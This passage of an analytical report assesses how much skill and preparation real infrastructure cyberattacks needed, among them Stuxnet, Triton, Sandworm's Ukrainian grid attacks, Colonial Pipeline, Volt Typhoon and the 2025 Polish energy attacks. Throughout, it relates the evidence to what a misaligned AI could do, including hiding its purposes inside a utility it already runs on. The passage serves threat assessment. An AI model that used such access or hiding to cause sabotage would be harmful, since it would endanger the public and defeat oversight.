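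Neither operation has a published budget, so any claim about which part cost most is an inference. For Triton, it is fairly safe to infer that the tool cost more than the break-in. The Treasury says the attackers got in by phishing, and E&E News describes a different but equally common route. Thousands of criminals can use either one. The tool had to match the exact model and version of safety equipment installed at Petro Rabigh, and a state research institute failed to build it correctly. At Natanz the break-in was itself expensive because it needed an insider, but the insider would have had nothing useful to deliver without the centrifuge specialists and the test plant.

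The two attacks also differed in how well they were rehearsed. Stuxnet's makers practised on replica machinery, and their code ran for almost three years before anyone identified it. Triton, in Zetter's judgement, "wasn't a fully developed and tested attack tool yet", and it tripped the plant twice in about two months. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but this is what we would expect if software for physical processes seldom works the first time. An attacker who wants to practise can buy the equipment and hire people who understand it, or can practise on a live plant and risk discovery with every mistake. FireEye's researchers, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that attacks of this kind often take years because the intruders have to learn the process. Lindsay similarly concluded from Stuxnet that the complexity of building such a weapon makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than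 people generally assume.

A fair objection is that both targets were exceptional. Brandon Valeriano, reviewing Slayton's work for ISSF, called the Stuxnet operation "enormous" and its target "hardened, unnetworked, isolated". Most pumping stations lack those protections. Zetter told the committee that Iran could not carry out an attack like Stuxnet but did not need to, because many American systems are connected directly to the internet with too little protection. Langner warned in *To kill a centrifuge* that neither ordinary security measures nor deterrence would be enough to stop copycats. Lee told the same hearing that Stuxnet could harm only one target, whereas a set of attack tools discovered in 2022 could work across many industries.

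Attackers have also interfered with safety systems at more ordinary targets. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that Iran-linked attackers tampered with the safety logic of controllers at water and energy sites.

Much of this objection is right. A large part of the effort behind Stuxnet went into staying hidden for years and sparing every other plant, and an attacker who cares about neither can skip that work. An attacker who only wants to stop a plant needs even less. The Triton intruders halted a large part of a refinery for more than a week without intending to, and a careless intruder, human or AI, might do the same. But they caused a safe shutdown of one site and left its machinery intact. To break the machinery or choose when the shutdown happened, they would have needed the knowledge they lacked. Reusable tools make it easier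 to reach a second plant's controllers, but the attacker still has to learn what a command will do to that plant's process. The 2022 tools don't test this, because defenders found them before anyone had used them.

After 2010 many experts expected a wave of imitations of Stuxnet. Zetter called it surprising that none came for five years, and she attributed the rarity of the most dangerous attacks to restraint, since the attackers "no doubt possess the capability". Restraint may well explain part of it, but Triton is weak evidence of that capability. Its makers had the backing of a military research institute and control of the safety system, yet they caused only two emergency stops, both unplanned.

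## Ukraine's power grid under cyberattack and bombardment

Hackers linked to the Russian state have attacked Ukraine's power grid at least four times since 2015, and Russian forces have also bombed it since October 2022. No other national grid has such a long public record of attacks. The hackers targeted ordinary electricity companies, so these cases are a better guide than Natanz to what it takes to cut off power to the public. They also allow a direct comparison between hacking and bombing.

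### December 2015: three electricity companies

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders began switching off substations, which change the grid's voltage and pass power on to surrounding districts. Operators at one company saw their cursors move by themselves. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on interviews with staff, reports that the intruders hit three regional companies within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. The US investigators could not examine the technical evidence, but the staff's accounts agreed. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

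More than 50 substations went down and power was back within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

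The attack was labour-intensive. Robert Lee of Dragos and Tim Conway of SANS, who both helped to investigate it, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that it took 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work. The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by erasing computers and flooding one company's call centre with calls.

It is less clear how long the attackers prepared. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer counts 19 months between the first phishing emails in May 2014 and the attack, with five months spent reaching the control systems and fourteen learning how to operate them. SANS and E-ISAC say only that the attackers could have been inside for six months or more. The 19-month figure assumes that the early emails let the attackers in, which Idaho National Laboratory considers likely.

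SANS and E-ISAC thought the attackers were well organised and well funded, and that their greatest strength was the patience to study their targets for a long time before striking several sites at once. Malware helped them get in and hampered the recovery, but they cut the power through the companies' own controls, much as an operator would. This takes far less knowledge of the industrial process than sabotaging a centrifuge, but the attackers still seem to have needed more than a year to acquire it.

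The companies restored power by sending engineers to the substations to work the equipment by hand. Lee and Conway object to treating the six hours as a defensive success. They think Ukraine recovered quickly because its operators still knew how to run a grid manually, as they did after a lightning strike. The companies had no plan for an intruder operating their controls. The equipment that carried the electricity was intact, but the attackers had ruined some of the devices that connected control rooms to substations, which left the companies without automation for almost a year.

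In the 575 days before the outage, the intruders left 34 traces that staff would have had a good chance of noticing, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Maschmeyer writes that all the affected companies discovered the break-in months in advance, but none reported it or acted on it. He attributes the attackers' success mainly to luck.

The attack affected less than 1 per cent of the population. Foreign newspapers called it an act of cyberwar, but few Ukrainian outlets covered it.

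### December 2016: a bigger aim and a shorter outage

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, hackers switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv. Maschmeyer attributes both this attack and the one in 2015 to Sandworm, a group that Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The grid lost 203 megawatts. Based on average consumption, he estimates that this was roughly enough for 600,000 Ukrainian households, but nobody counted the homes that lost power. The national grid operator, Ukrenergo, had learned from the 2015 attack, and it switched to manual control and restored all the power in 75 minutes.

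Software now did most of the work that people had done by hand in 2015. Lee and Conway say that it reduced 45 minutes of work by 20 people to 45 seconds, and that the attackers could have reused it at any transmission substation with the same equipment. Preparing this attack, including writing the software, took longer than preparing the first. Maschmeyer puts it at 31 months from the same emails in May 2014, so the group spent another year on it after the first blackout.

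At first the result looked like a weaker repeat of 2015. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a summary of the company's first analysis in June 2017, said the public should expect outages of hours or days from such software, not weeks or months. Two years later, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik reexamined the evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, he believes the attackers also meant to disable protection devices, which would have left transmission equipment exposed to physical damage. If the equipment had broken, the outage might have lasted "months or longer".

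The attempt failed because the attackers made mistakes in their code. They had also meant to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer. Slowik does not claim that correct code would have been enough, since other safeguards on the grid might still have prevented the damage.

He inferred the attackers' intentions from the software they left behind, so his account is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they could have done. If it is right, the 2016 attack resembles Triton, which failed in Saudi Arabia the following year. In both, state-backed specialists reached the devices that protect the machinery, but their software did not work. By then, the attackers in Ukraine could switch off a substation but not damage it. Maschmeyer cites an earlier Dragos finding that it would be "very difficult" to use the technique for damage at scale. That is compatible with Lee and Conway's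 claim about reuse, because opening breakers at many substations is much easier than breaking equipment at them.

### 2022: faster preparation and better defence

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Six weeks later, Sandworm was ready to cut off electricity again, this time on a grid serving 2 million people. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* gives the government's account. The intruders first got in in February and scheduled the attack for 8 April. Unnamed partners warned Ukraine the day before, and the government stopped the attack with help from Microsoft and the Slovak security company ESET.

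In a leaked early report, Ukraine's computer emergency team said that the hackers had briefly turned off nine stations. Officials replied that they knew of only one affected substation, with up to nine outgoing lines, and that one of those lines may have been idle for a minute. The government had an obvious interest in reporting complete success, but by either account the public hardly noticed the attack. In 2015, hackers had caused a blackout after a year and a half of access because nobody acted on the signs, but in 2022 a day's warning was enough to prevent one.

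The fourth attack did coincide with an outage. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings of the security company Mandiant, which responded to the attack. The intruders had entered the organisation's network by June 2022, may have had access to its control system for up to three months, and probably developed the attack in about two. It seems to have been ready about three weeks before they used it. On 10 October they probably switched off substations, and an unplanned outage followed. That day Russia also began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in a number of cities, including the victim's. Two days later the intruders erased computers in the office network but left the control system alone. The investigators suspected poor coordination within the group.

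Proska and colleagues do not say how many customers lost power or for how long, and this may be impossible to establish. Victor Zhora, then head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, took part in the investigation and found it "unclear" whether the hackers had caused the outage, because the missiles had unbalanced the whole grid (quoted in Maschmeyer, *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, 2024). If they did, their effect was too small to measure next to that of the strikes.

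The clearest change over the seven years is that the group prepared its attacks faster. It needed about fourteen months to get from access to the control systems to a working attack in 2015, and about two in 2022. One Mandiant analyst spoke of a "new era". Maschmeyer disagrees, because the 2022 attack used knowledge of a particular control product that the group had been gathering since its first two attacks. On that view, two months is how long an attack takes someone who already has that knowledge. The same would apply to any attacker who acquired the knowledge another way, including an AI, though only for equipment of that kind. The faster attacks did not cause larger outages. Of the confirmed outages caused by hacking in the series, the one in 2015 still affected the most customers, unless Maschmeyer's rough conversion for 2016 is about right, and the 2016 outage lasted little more than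 an hour.

### Missiles and drones

The strikes of October 2022 cut off power to millions of people across much of eastern Ukraine, according to Maschmeyer. The strikes continue four years later, and Ukraine is entering its fifth winter under bombardment.

At the end of October 2026, LB.ua's *Уже без оптимістичного сценарію. Російські масовані атаки погіршили прогнози на зиму* reported that mass Russian attacks had worsened the outlook for the winter. Ukraine was exporting less electricity and importing more, and scheduled power cuts continued. On 8 November, attacks left 600,000 people without electricity in one region, Dnipropetrovsk, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.

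Within another week Russia had damaged ten facilities of the energy company DTEK in the region around Kyiv. Mukhina (2026) writes in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* that repairs there were taking four days and that only a third of Ukraine's transformers had shielding against such strikes. President Zelenskyy said almost 700,000 families nationwide were without power.

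Many more people had electricity for only part of the day. By 25 November, cuts in some regions lasted up to 16 hours a day, according to Ukrenergo figures in LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026), which attributes the cuts to shelling and the onset of cold weather. Such cuts can make a flat in a tower block very hard to live in. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes a woman who fears for her mother in Kyiv, whose apartment building depends on electricity.

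The table compares the cyberattacks and the strikes by person-hours without service. It assumes that each customer, household or family is three people, and that everyone stayed without service until the last person was reconnected. The results are therefore rough, and those for the cyberattacks are probably too high.

| Event | Without power | Duration | Person-hours without service |
|---|---|---|---|
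| Cyberattack, December 2015 | 225,000 customers | 6 hours | 4 million |
| Cyberattack, December 2016 | about 600,000 households | 75 minutes | 2 million |
| Cyberattack, April 2022 | one line idle for a minute, if that | – | close to 0 |
| Cyberattack, October 2022 | unknown | unknown | lost among the effects of the missiles |
| Strikes around Kyiv, November 2026 | 203,000 families | 4 days | 58 million |

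The damage in one region in about a week comes to about fourteen times that of the most disruptive cyberattack in the series. The nationwide figure is larger. If 700,000 families had no power for a full day, that would add 50 million person-hours.

The 2015 attack was also much smaller than the accidental Iberian blackout of 2025, which cut off at least 50 million people. Even if they were without power for only five hours on average, that would be 250 million person-hours, more than sixty times as many as the Russian hackers caused with 20 people and a year or more of preparation. The hackers switched off parts of the grid but did not set off a cascade that spread to the rest, and there is no sign that they knew how to.

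### Destruction and repetition

After both successful cyberattacks, power returned as soon as crews took manual control, because the lines and transformers still worked. Crews cannot restore power this way when a transformer has burnt out. This difference is the simplest explanation for why outages lasted hours after the cyberattacks but days after bombardment, and the evidence fits it well.

Ukraine's power shortages last for months because Russia keeps attacking the grid. Four days is a fast repair for a bombed network, and if Russia had struck once and stopped, most customers might have had power again within a week. But Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reports that new strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. The damage builds up, and cold weather then raises demand on the equipment that still works.

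Hackers have found it much harder to repeat an attack. Sandworm waited a year after its first blackout, and by then Ukrenergo had worked out how to respond. Defenders learn from each attack where the intruders are and how they work. An attack may also remove the means of carrying out the next one, because hackers cannot remotely control a substation that engineers are running by hand. The companies attacked in 2015 were still running substations by hand two months later. Defenders learn from missile strikes too, but a second strike does not depend on the victim's computers.

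The bombardment both damages equipment and causes continued interference, neither of which slowed the Iberian restart. Sandworm seems to have tried to damage heavy equipment through cyberattacks alone only once, at one operator, and failed.

### Restraint, defence and inside access

Ukraine's experience could still understate what hackers can do to a grid. Before the invasion, many commentators expected a cyberattack to black out the country at once. Atlantic Council (2025) describes how this never happened. The reason may be that such an attack is very hard, but there are three other possible explanations.

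Russia may plausibly have held back in 2015, when the attackers did little lasting harm to the grid even though they controlled the companies' systems. A Ukrainian official told Maschmeyer that the main purpose of the 2016 attack was probably to cause distress. But if Slowik is right, the group was already trying to wreck equipment that year and failed because of its own mistakes. Restraint has been hard to believe since October 2022, because Russia has been bombing substations and so has no objection to causing blackouts.

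Russia may, however, have had little need for hackers once it was using missiles. This limits what we can conclude about a misaligned AI, which would presumably have no missiles and might put all its effort into hacking. Russia's choice is good evidence that explosives worked better than hacking, but weaker evidence that Russia had reached the limit of what hacking could do.

Russia may also have been badly organised for the task. Wilde (2022), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that its military information units were still at an early stage and built mainly for counterpropaganda, and that bureaucratic rivalries favoured subversion over supporting a war. The clumsy follow-up to the October 2022 attack is consistent with this, and a better-organised attacker might have done more with the same access.

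The third explanation is that Ukraine had become very good at defence. CyberScoop reports that John Hultquist of Mandiant said after the failed attack of April 2022 that strong defenders were one reason attacks there had been moderate. Maschmeyer, who is generally sceptical about the power of cyberattacks, also sees "a strong case" that the skill of Ukraine's network defenders is the main reason there were no worse attacks. This explanation is the most convincing of the three because there is a documented attack that the defenders stopped. It also means that Ukraine's results since 2022 may not carry over to a country whose electricity companies have never dealt with Sandworm.

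Maschmeyer's theory is that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to weaken another. The grid attacks fit this reasonably well, since they took long preparation and had modest results. Sandworm gave up control in its most damaging operation, the June 2017 release of NotPetya. This self-spreading program destroyed the data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, reached 65 countries including Russia, and lowered Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5 per cent. It took six months to prepare and harmed business computers rather than the grid.

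Attackers can also get around the trade-off with inside access. In March 2022 hackers cut off more than 80 per cent of the customers of UKRTelecom, a large Ukrainian internet provider, for nearly 24 hours. Maschmeyer reports that they needed only a month to prepare because they had the login of an employee in occupied territory. In December 2023 Sandworm disabled the mobile network Kyivstar, which had millions of customers, and the head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service said that the group got in through a company insider. By comparison, an attack that permanently disabled satellite modems across Europe on the day of the invasion apparently had no inside help and probably took more than a year of work.

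These were communications companies, where wiping computers is enough to stop the service, so the cases provide little evidence about what it takes to break a transformer. They do suggest that much of the preparation for the grid attacks went into getting access and learning to use it.

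## Colonial Pipeline and Volt Typhoon: shutdown without control, access without shutdown

An attack that reaches only a company's office computers can still stop fuel supply. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, and the company shut down its own pipeline for more than five days. American agencies say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, kept access to infrastructure companies for years, but no outage has been publicly attributed to it.

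### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial's pipeline system runs for 5,500 miles, from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. The company's chief executive told Congress that the system carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast and serves more than 50 million people (Blount 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). A criminal group called DarkSide copied company data and then used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

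An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, staff began closing the line at about 5:55, and by 6:10 the whole line had stopped. Colonial began returning its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, five and a half days later. The whole system had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000.

The break-in took little skill by the standards of Stuxnet or Triton. Most of the detail comes from the transcript of a Senate hearing, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022). Blount believed the group had used an old remote-access account that needed only a password and should no longer have been active. He said the password was complicated, and a month after the attack investigators still did not know how the group had obtained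 it. The committee's chairman said the intruders took nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours. None of this required knowledge of pipelines. The security company Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders reached the operational network, and Blount said DarkSide does not typically try to.

Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, on 8 May. The key it received worked, but not perfectly. *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (Tucker and Fox, 2021) reported that the Justice Department recovered most of the money a month later.

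Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran dry. Drivers who feared a shortage bought all they could, and Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues. This panic buying made the shortage worse, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the missing deliveries.

Person-hours without service can't be used to measure this disruption, because there is no count of the people who went without fuel. If all 50 million people had gone without it for the whole closure, the total would be about 6.6 billion person-hours, more than for a three-week blackout of a region of 10 million. But many of them still had fuel in their cars or found an open station.

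### Why the company stopped, and why restarting took days

Blount said staff stopped the pipeline to keep the attack out of the computers that run it, because they did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. He told the Senate that even a "one percent chance" of those computers being compromised justified a shutdown. Any Colonial employee may stop work over a safety concern, so the supervisor did not have to wait for an executive's approval. The company also could not rule out a physical attack, and its staff drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line.

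Blount's testimony does not support the alternative explanation that Colonial shut down because it could no longer bill its customers. He said that seven finance systems were only coming back into use a month after the attack, when fuel had already been flowing for weeks. Still, losing billing could plausibly stop a company like Colonial, which carries fuel it does not own and has to track whose it is.

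The timing supports Blount's account of the shutdown as prudent, although he had an interest in presenting it that way, since the likely alternative was that his company had closed half the East Coast's fuel supply for no reason. Less than 75 minutes passed between the discovery of the note and the complete halt, which is too short for anyone to have worked out the commercial consequences.

Caution explains why Colonial shut the pipeline on the first day better than it explains why the pipeline was still shut on the fifth. Blount said Colonial needed to restore certain critical IT systems before it could restart safely, and it took days to find out what the attackers had done and work through the backups. Staff were running some local lines by hand within hours. They considered doing the same for the whole system but decided repairing the computers would be faster. Many of the people who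 had once run the line manually had retired. Ukraine recovered faster in 2015 because its crews still knew how to operate the grid manually.

### How much a self-imposed shutdown lowers the bar

In a self-imposed shutdown, an operator stops equipment that still works. The attacker needs no process knowledge because the operator's staff supply it. Colonial's control room could close 260 delivery points in fifteen minutes without damaging anything, which DarkSide could not have done. DarkSide's attack affected far more people than the attacks in Ukraine that Russian state hackers spent a year or more preparing.

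The Colonial shutdown therefore lowers the estimate of the skill needed to cause a disruption lasting days. Such a disruption could also happen without anyone intending it. DarkSide wanted money, and an AI agent that corrupted a company's business systems by mistake might alarm control-room staff just as much if they could not tell how far the problem had spread.

The Colonial shutdown is much weaker evidence about longer disruptions. The pipes and pumps were intact, and Colonial had kept the line under pressure so that it could restart sooner. The company also had strong reasons to reopen quickly and could decide for itself when it was safe to restart. The scale was unusual too, because few companies carry 45 per cent of a region's fuel, and the same break-in at a small utility would affect a town or two.

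An attacker also can't rely on the operator to shut down. Blount's staff stopped the pipeline because they didn't know whether the attack had reached the operational network, and a company that can show this network is clean has less reason to stop. Colonial later hired Dragos, among others, to strengthen its network segmentation.

### Volt Typhoon's years inside American networks

Unlike DarkSide, which had to announce itself to be paid, Volt Typhoon has tried to stay hidden. Its longest reported dwell time is "at least five years", in some victims' IT networks, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an alert that CISA published with the NSA, the FBI and several allied governments in February 2024. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were small organisations that serve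 larger ones or important locations.

Once it had working logins, the group did little except study the network and return to the same organisations over several years, apparently to check that it could still get in.

Volt Typhoon's five years of access to an office network does not mean it could operate the control systems for that long. The agencies say the group could reach operational systems in some cases. They describe one confirmed intrusion in which it had moved into a control system and could have reached a second.

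Volt Typhoon's best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility serving two small towns in Massachusetts. The intruders probably had access from February to November 2023, more than 300 days, according to ITPro's *300 days under the radar*. Littleton was already installing Dragos' monitoring equipment when the intrusion was discovered, and then sped up the work. SecurityWeek's headline, *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, makes the utility sound like a national grid operator.

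Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to the equipment. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*, a case study for customers, says the intruders collected data on operational systems and were active "close to" the operational network. It adds that Littleton had been mixing office and operational traffic on one network. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade magazine's article, says segmentation kept the intruders out of the operational network altogether. Both could be true if the separation was only partial. Neither account says the intruders controlled any equipment.

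Discovering an intruder led Colonial to shut down, but it doesn't always have that effect. Littleton removed the intruders and redesigned its network, and neither account of its response mentions any interruption to power or water.

### The official account of its purpose, and China's denial

CISA and its partners concluded "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to move from office networks to operational ones and disrupt them in a crisis or war. They inferred this from the group's behaviour, including a choice of targets that did not fit ordinary spying. Water utilities, for example, hold few secrets worth five years of effort. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with medium confidence and only about communications between the United States and Asia (Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*).

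Officials usually connect this to Taiwan. The Record's *Any number given of Volt Typhoon victims ‘likely an underestimate,’ CISA says* describes an aim of slowing American military mobilisation and quotes a senior official saying the purpose was to "cause disruption and sow societal panic". The Pacific island of Guam would matter in a war over Taiwan, and the US Navy is the largest customer of its only power utility. But in TechRadar's *Guam's critical infrastructure is under attack*, Frank Lujan, chief technical officer for about 40 of the island's government agencies, says he has seen no evidence of a compromise and calls it an "illusion".

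China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has denied that China was behind Volt Typhoon, saying that it was a transnational ransomware group and that American agencies and security companies blamed China to win larger budgets. This is hard to reconcile with the group's behaviour, because ransomware groups make money by demanding ransoms, and Volt Typhoon spent years inside a network without demanding one. China's cybersecurity agency also relied on work by the company ThreatMon, which said that the agency had misrepresented that work, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of ‘false and baseless’ claims*.

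The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility for Volt Typhoon at a secret meeting in December 2024. According to the passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission connected with US support for Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dismissed the story as "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). The Journal's sources are anonymous, and even if the story is accurate, China may have wanted the Americans to believe it could do more than it can.

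### Removed or still there?

American officials contradicted each other about whether Volt Typhoon had managed to stay in American networks. At a conference in July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said the group had wanted to stay hidden in those networks and "really failed" (The Record's *NSA*). An FBI official added that publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and change their methods. About two weeks later, Steve Casapulla, a senior CISA official, said "They are in those systems" (CyberScoop's *Feds still trying to crack Volt Typhoon hackers’ intentions, goals*).

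The evidence since then favours Casapulla. In February 2026 Dragos reported that Volt Typhoon had kept attacking American utilities throughout 2025, and had shifted from copying office data towards interacting with devices connected to operational networks and stealing sensor readings. Robert Lee, its chief executive, said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find" (The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the intruders, but that many water utilities never would. Dragos (2026) also identified a second group linked to these operations, which Lee said breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon.

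Lee's claim about undiscovered sites cannot be checked, and Lee's company has an interest in it because it sells detection. But researchers at Lumen, a telecommunications company, have since found Volt Typhoon activity independently. They described a changing set of hijacked devices that the group had used to hide its traffic since late 2023, and more heavily after the FBI disrupted an earlier network in early 2024. They had notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations (Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who said Energy Department facilities were also affected.

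Walter may have been right about the intrusions that investigators had found by 2024. Later reports suggest that the group lost much of that access and then gained more. The reports do not show how many of the hundreds of victims had intruders near their operational equipment.

### What unused access is worth

Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a capable group can stay inside poorly monitored utilities for years. Lumen's lead researcher described "considerable effort" spent purely on making the operations hard to trace, and the group seems to have had another team to gain initial access for it. An intruder probably needs much less capability at a small utility with no monitoring than at a large power company. A misaligned AI already installed at such a small utility would need to hide only its purposes.

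It is unknown whether Volt Typhoon's access could have produced large physical effects. The group may be waiting for a war, as the agencies believe, it may fear retaliation, or it may not yet know how to do much damage. Outside observers could not tell which. Sandworm needed more than a year to learn to use the control systems it reached in Ukraine, and Volt Typhoon spent most of its reported years in office networks, where there is less to learn about a physical process. The theft of sensor readings in 2025 is therefore more worrying than the five-year figure, because such data could help the group learn how the physical process works.

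Casapulla said that CISA still did not know what the intrusions would lead to. One of his concerns was that ports could lose the databases that track cargo, which could close them without any damage to their machinery. Such a shutdown would resemble Colonial more than Stuxnet, and its length would depend mostly on how quickly the ports could restore their records or find a way to operate without them.

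## Poland's wind farms and heating plants, December 2025

Volt Typhoon has so far held its access in reserve. On 29 December 2025, attackers used their access to destroy what they could at more than 30 wind and solar farms, two heating plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The attack came during freezing weather and snowstorms, but no customer lost electricity or heat.

Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, published two reports on the attacks. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from January 2026, compares them to arson and finds no attempt to extort money. The *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August, adds the attack on the second heating plant, which took investigators more than three months to understand.

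| Target | What the attackers reached | What they damaged or stopped | Supply to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 wind and solar farms | Control and communication equipment where each farm joins the grid | Controllers and communication devices, some beyond repair | Generation continued |
| Plant heating almost half a million customers | Administrator accounts for the plant's computers | Some data on server disks | Heat continued |
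| Plant heating 50,000 people | Controllers that run the plant | A steam turbine and the water treatment system, for a short time | Heat and electricity continued |
| Manufacturing company | Administrator access to its network | An unknown amount of data | Not a utility |

### The wind and solar farms

The attackers targeted the unstaffed substations where the farms connect to the grid. A controller in each substation lets the regional grid operator monitor and control the site remotely. The attackers damaged these controllers, partly with automated commands, and the operators lost contact with the farms. They also wiped some of the computers that display a substation's status and, in two cases, disabled protection devices. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, said there was a way to repair the controllers but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore on site,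 according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*.

The attackers got in through basic security failings. Remote access required only a password, and much of the equipment still had its factory settings. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why small sites like these are exposed. Owners build them on tight budgets, run them remotely and often use the same set-up at several sites. Many sites are also too small to be covered by the security rules for large power stations.

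How much expertise this part of the attack took is debatable. Dragos argued that taking over such equipment required detailed knowledge of how its owners had set it up, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. CERT Polska's report, published three days after Dragos', suggests the attack took less skill, because a method that works at one site will work at every site with the same settings. Where an operator's computer had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. They still had to know how to ruin several kinds of industrial equipment, which an ordinary criminal group would have no reason to learn.

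The attackers had access to some sites for at least three weeks. CERT Polska found that they had altered operators' computers on 8 December and searched the networks of other farms on Christmas Day. It could not establish when they first broke in, because on the day of the attack they reset the devices they had used to get in and erased the records.

The affected sites had a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5 per cent of Poland's power output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026), a summary of press coverage of Dragos' analysis. One large nuclear reactor has about the same capacity. The percentage makes sense only as a share of Poland's actual generation, which averaged about 20 gigawatts in 2025. It would be much smaller as a share of the country's total generating capacity.

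### The heating plants and the manufacturer

Both heating plants are combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and use the leftover heat to warm buildings. CERT Polska found evidence of suspicious activity at the larger one between March and July 2025 and again late in the year. It could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible both times. But the earlier intruders studied the industrial control systems, stole a database of logins and then went quiet, which looks like preparation for a later attack. By December, the attackers had accounts that let them move freely through the plant's systems.

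On 29 December the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the plant's network. Security software detected and stopped it on more than 100 computers where it was already running. The attackers modified the wiper and tried again the same day, but failed. They destroyed some data on server disks by another method.

CERT Polska's short summary of its January report says the attackers meant to cut off the heat. ESET, whose software blocked the wiper, found nothing in it aimed at industrial equipment, so it could not have done this directly. A plant that loses its office computers may still have to stop, as Colonial Pipeline did, or staff may be able to keep it running by hand.

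The smaller plant was the only energy site where the attackers interrupted production. They reached it from one of the wind farms, through a communications network that should not have let one company's equipment connect to another's. They were exploring that network by 18 December, then spent about a week studying the plant. Around 7:00 on 29 December, they stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down.

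Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in its network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. According to CERT Polska, the outage was short, and customers noticed nothing because the operators responded quickly.

The company did not realise its plant had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. Resetting the controllers had deleted their logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long. Engineers at Petro Rabigh had similarly failed to recognise the first Triton shutdown as an attack.

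If less had been happening that day, the stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's error. Tonkin (2026), in *2026 Electric OT Threat Trends and Defensive Priorities*, says that 82 per cent of organisations have no criteria for deciding when an unexplained fault calls for a cyber investigation. The figure comes from a company that sells such investigations, but the Polish case also suggests that an attack can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. The public record probably omits some small successful attacks. It is much less likely to omit large ones, because a regional blackout leads to months of official investigation.

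The manufacturing company had no connection to the other targets, and CERT Polska thinks the attackers chose it because they happened to be able to get in. They used a different wiper there, and CERT Polska does not say how much data the company lost. CERT Polska believes an AI model wrote most of this wiper. One part contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and a technique apparently meant to save time made the program slower. AI seems to have saved the attackers some work without giving them better code, though newer models would probably do better. Using AI also helped hide who they were, because the program had no distinctive features that investigators could compare with earlier malware.

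### Which Russian group

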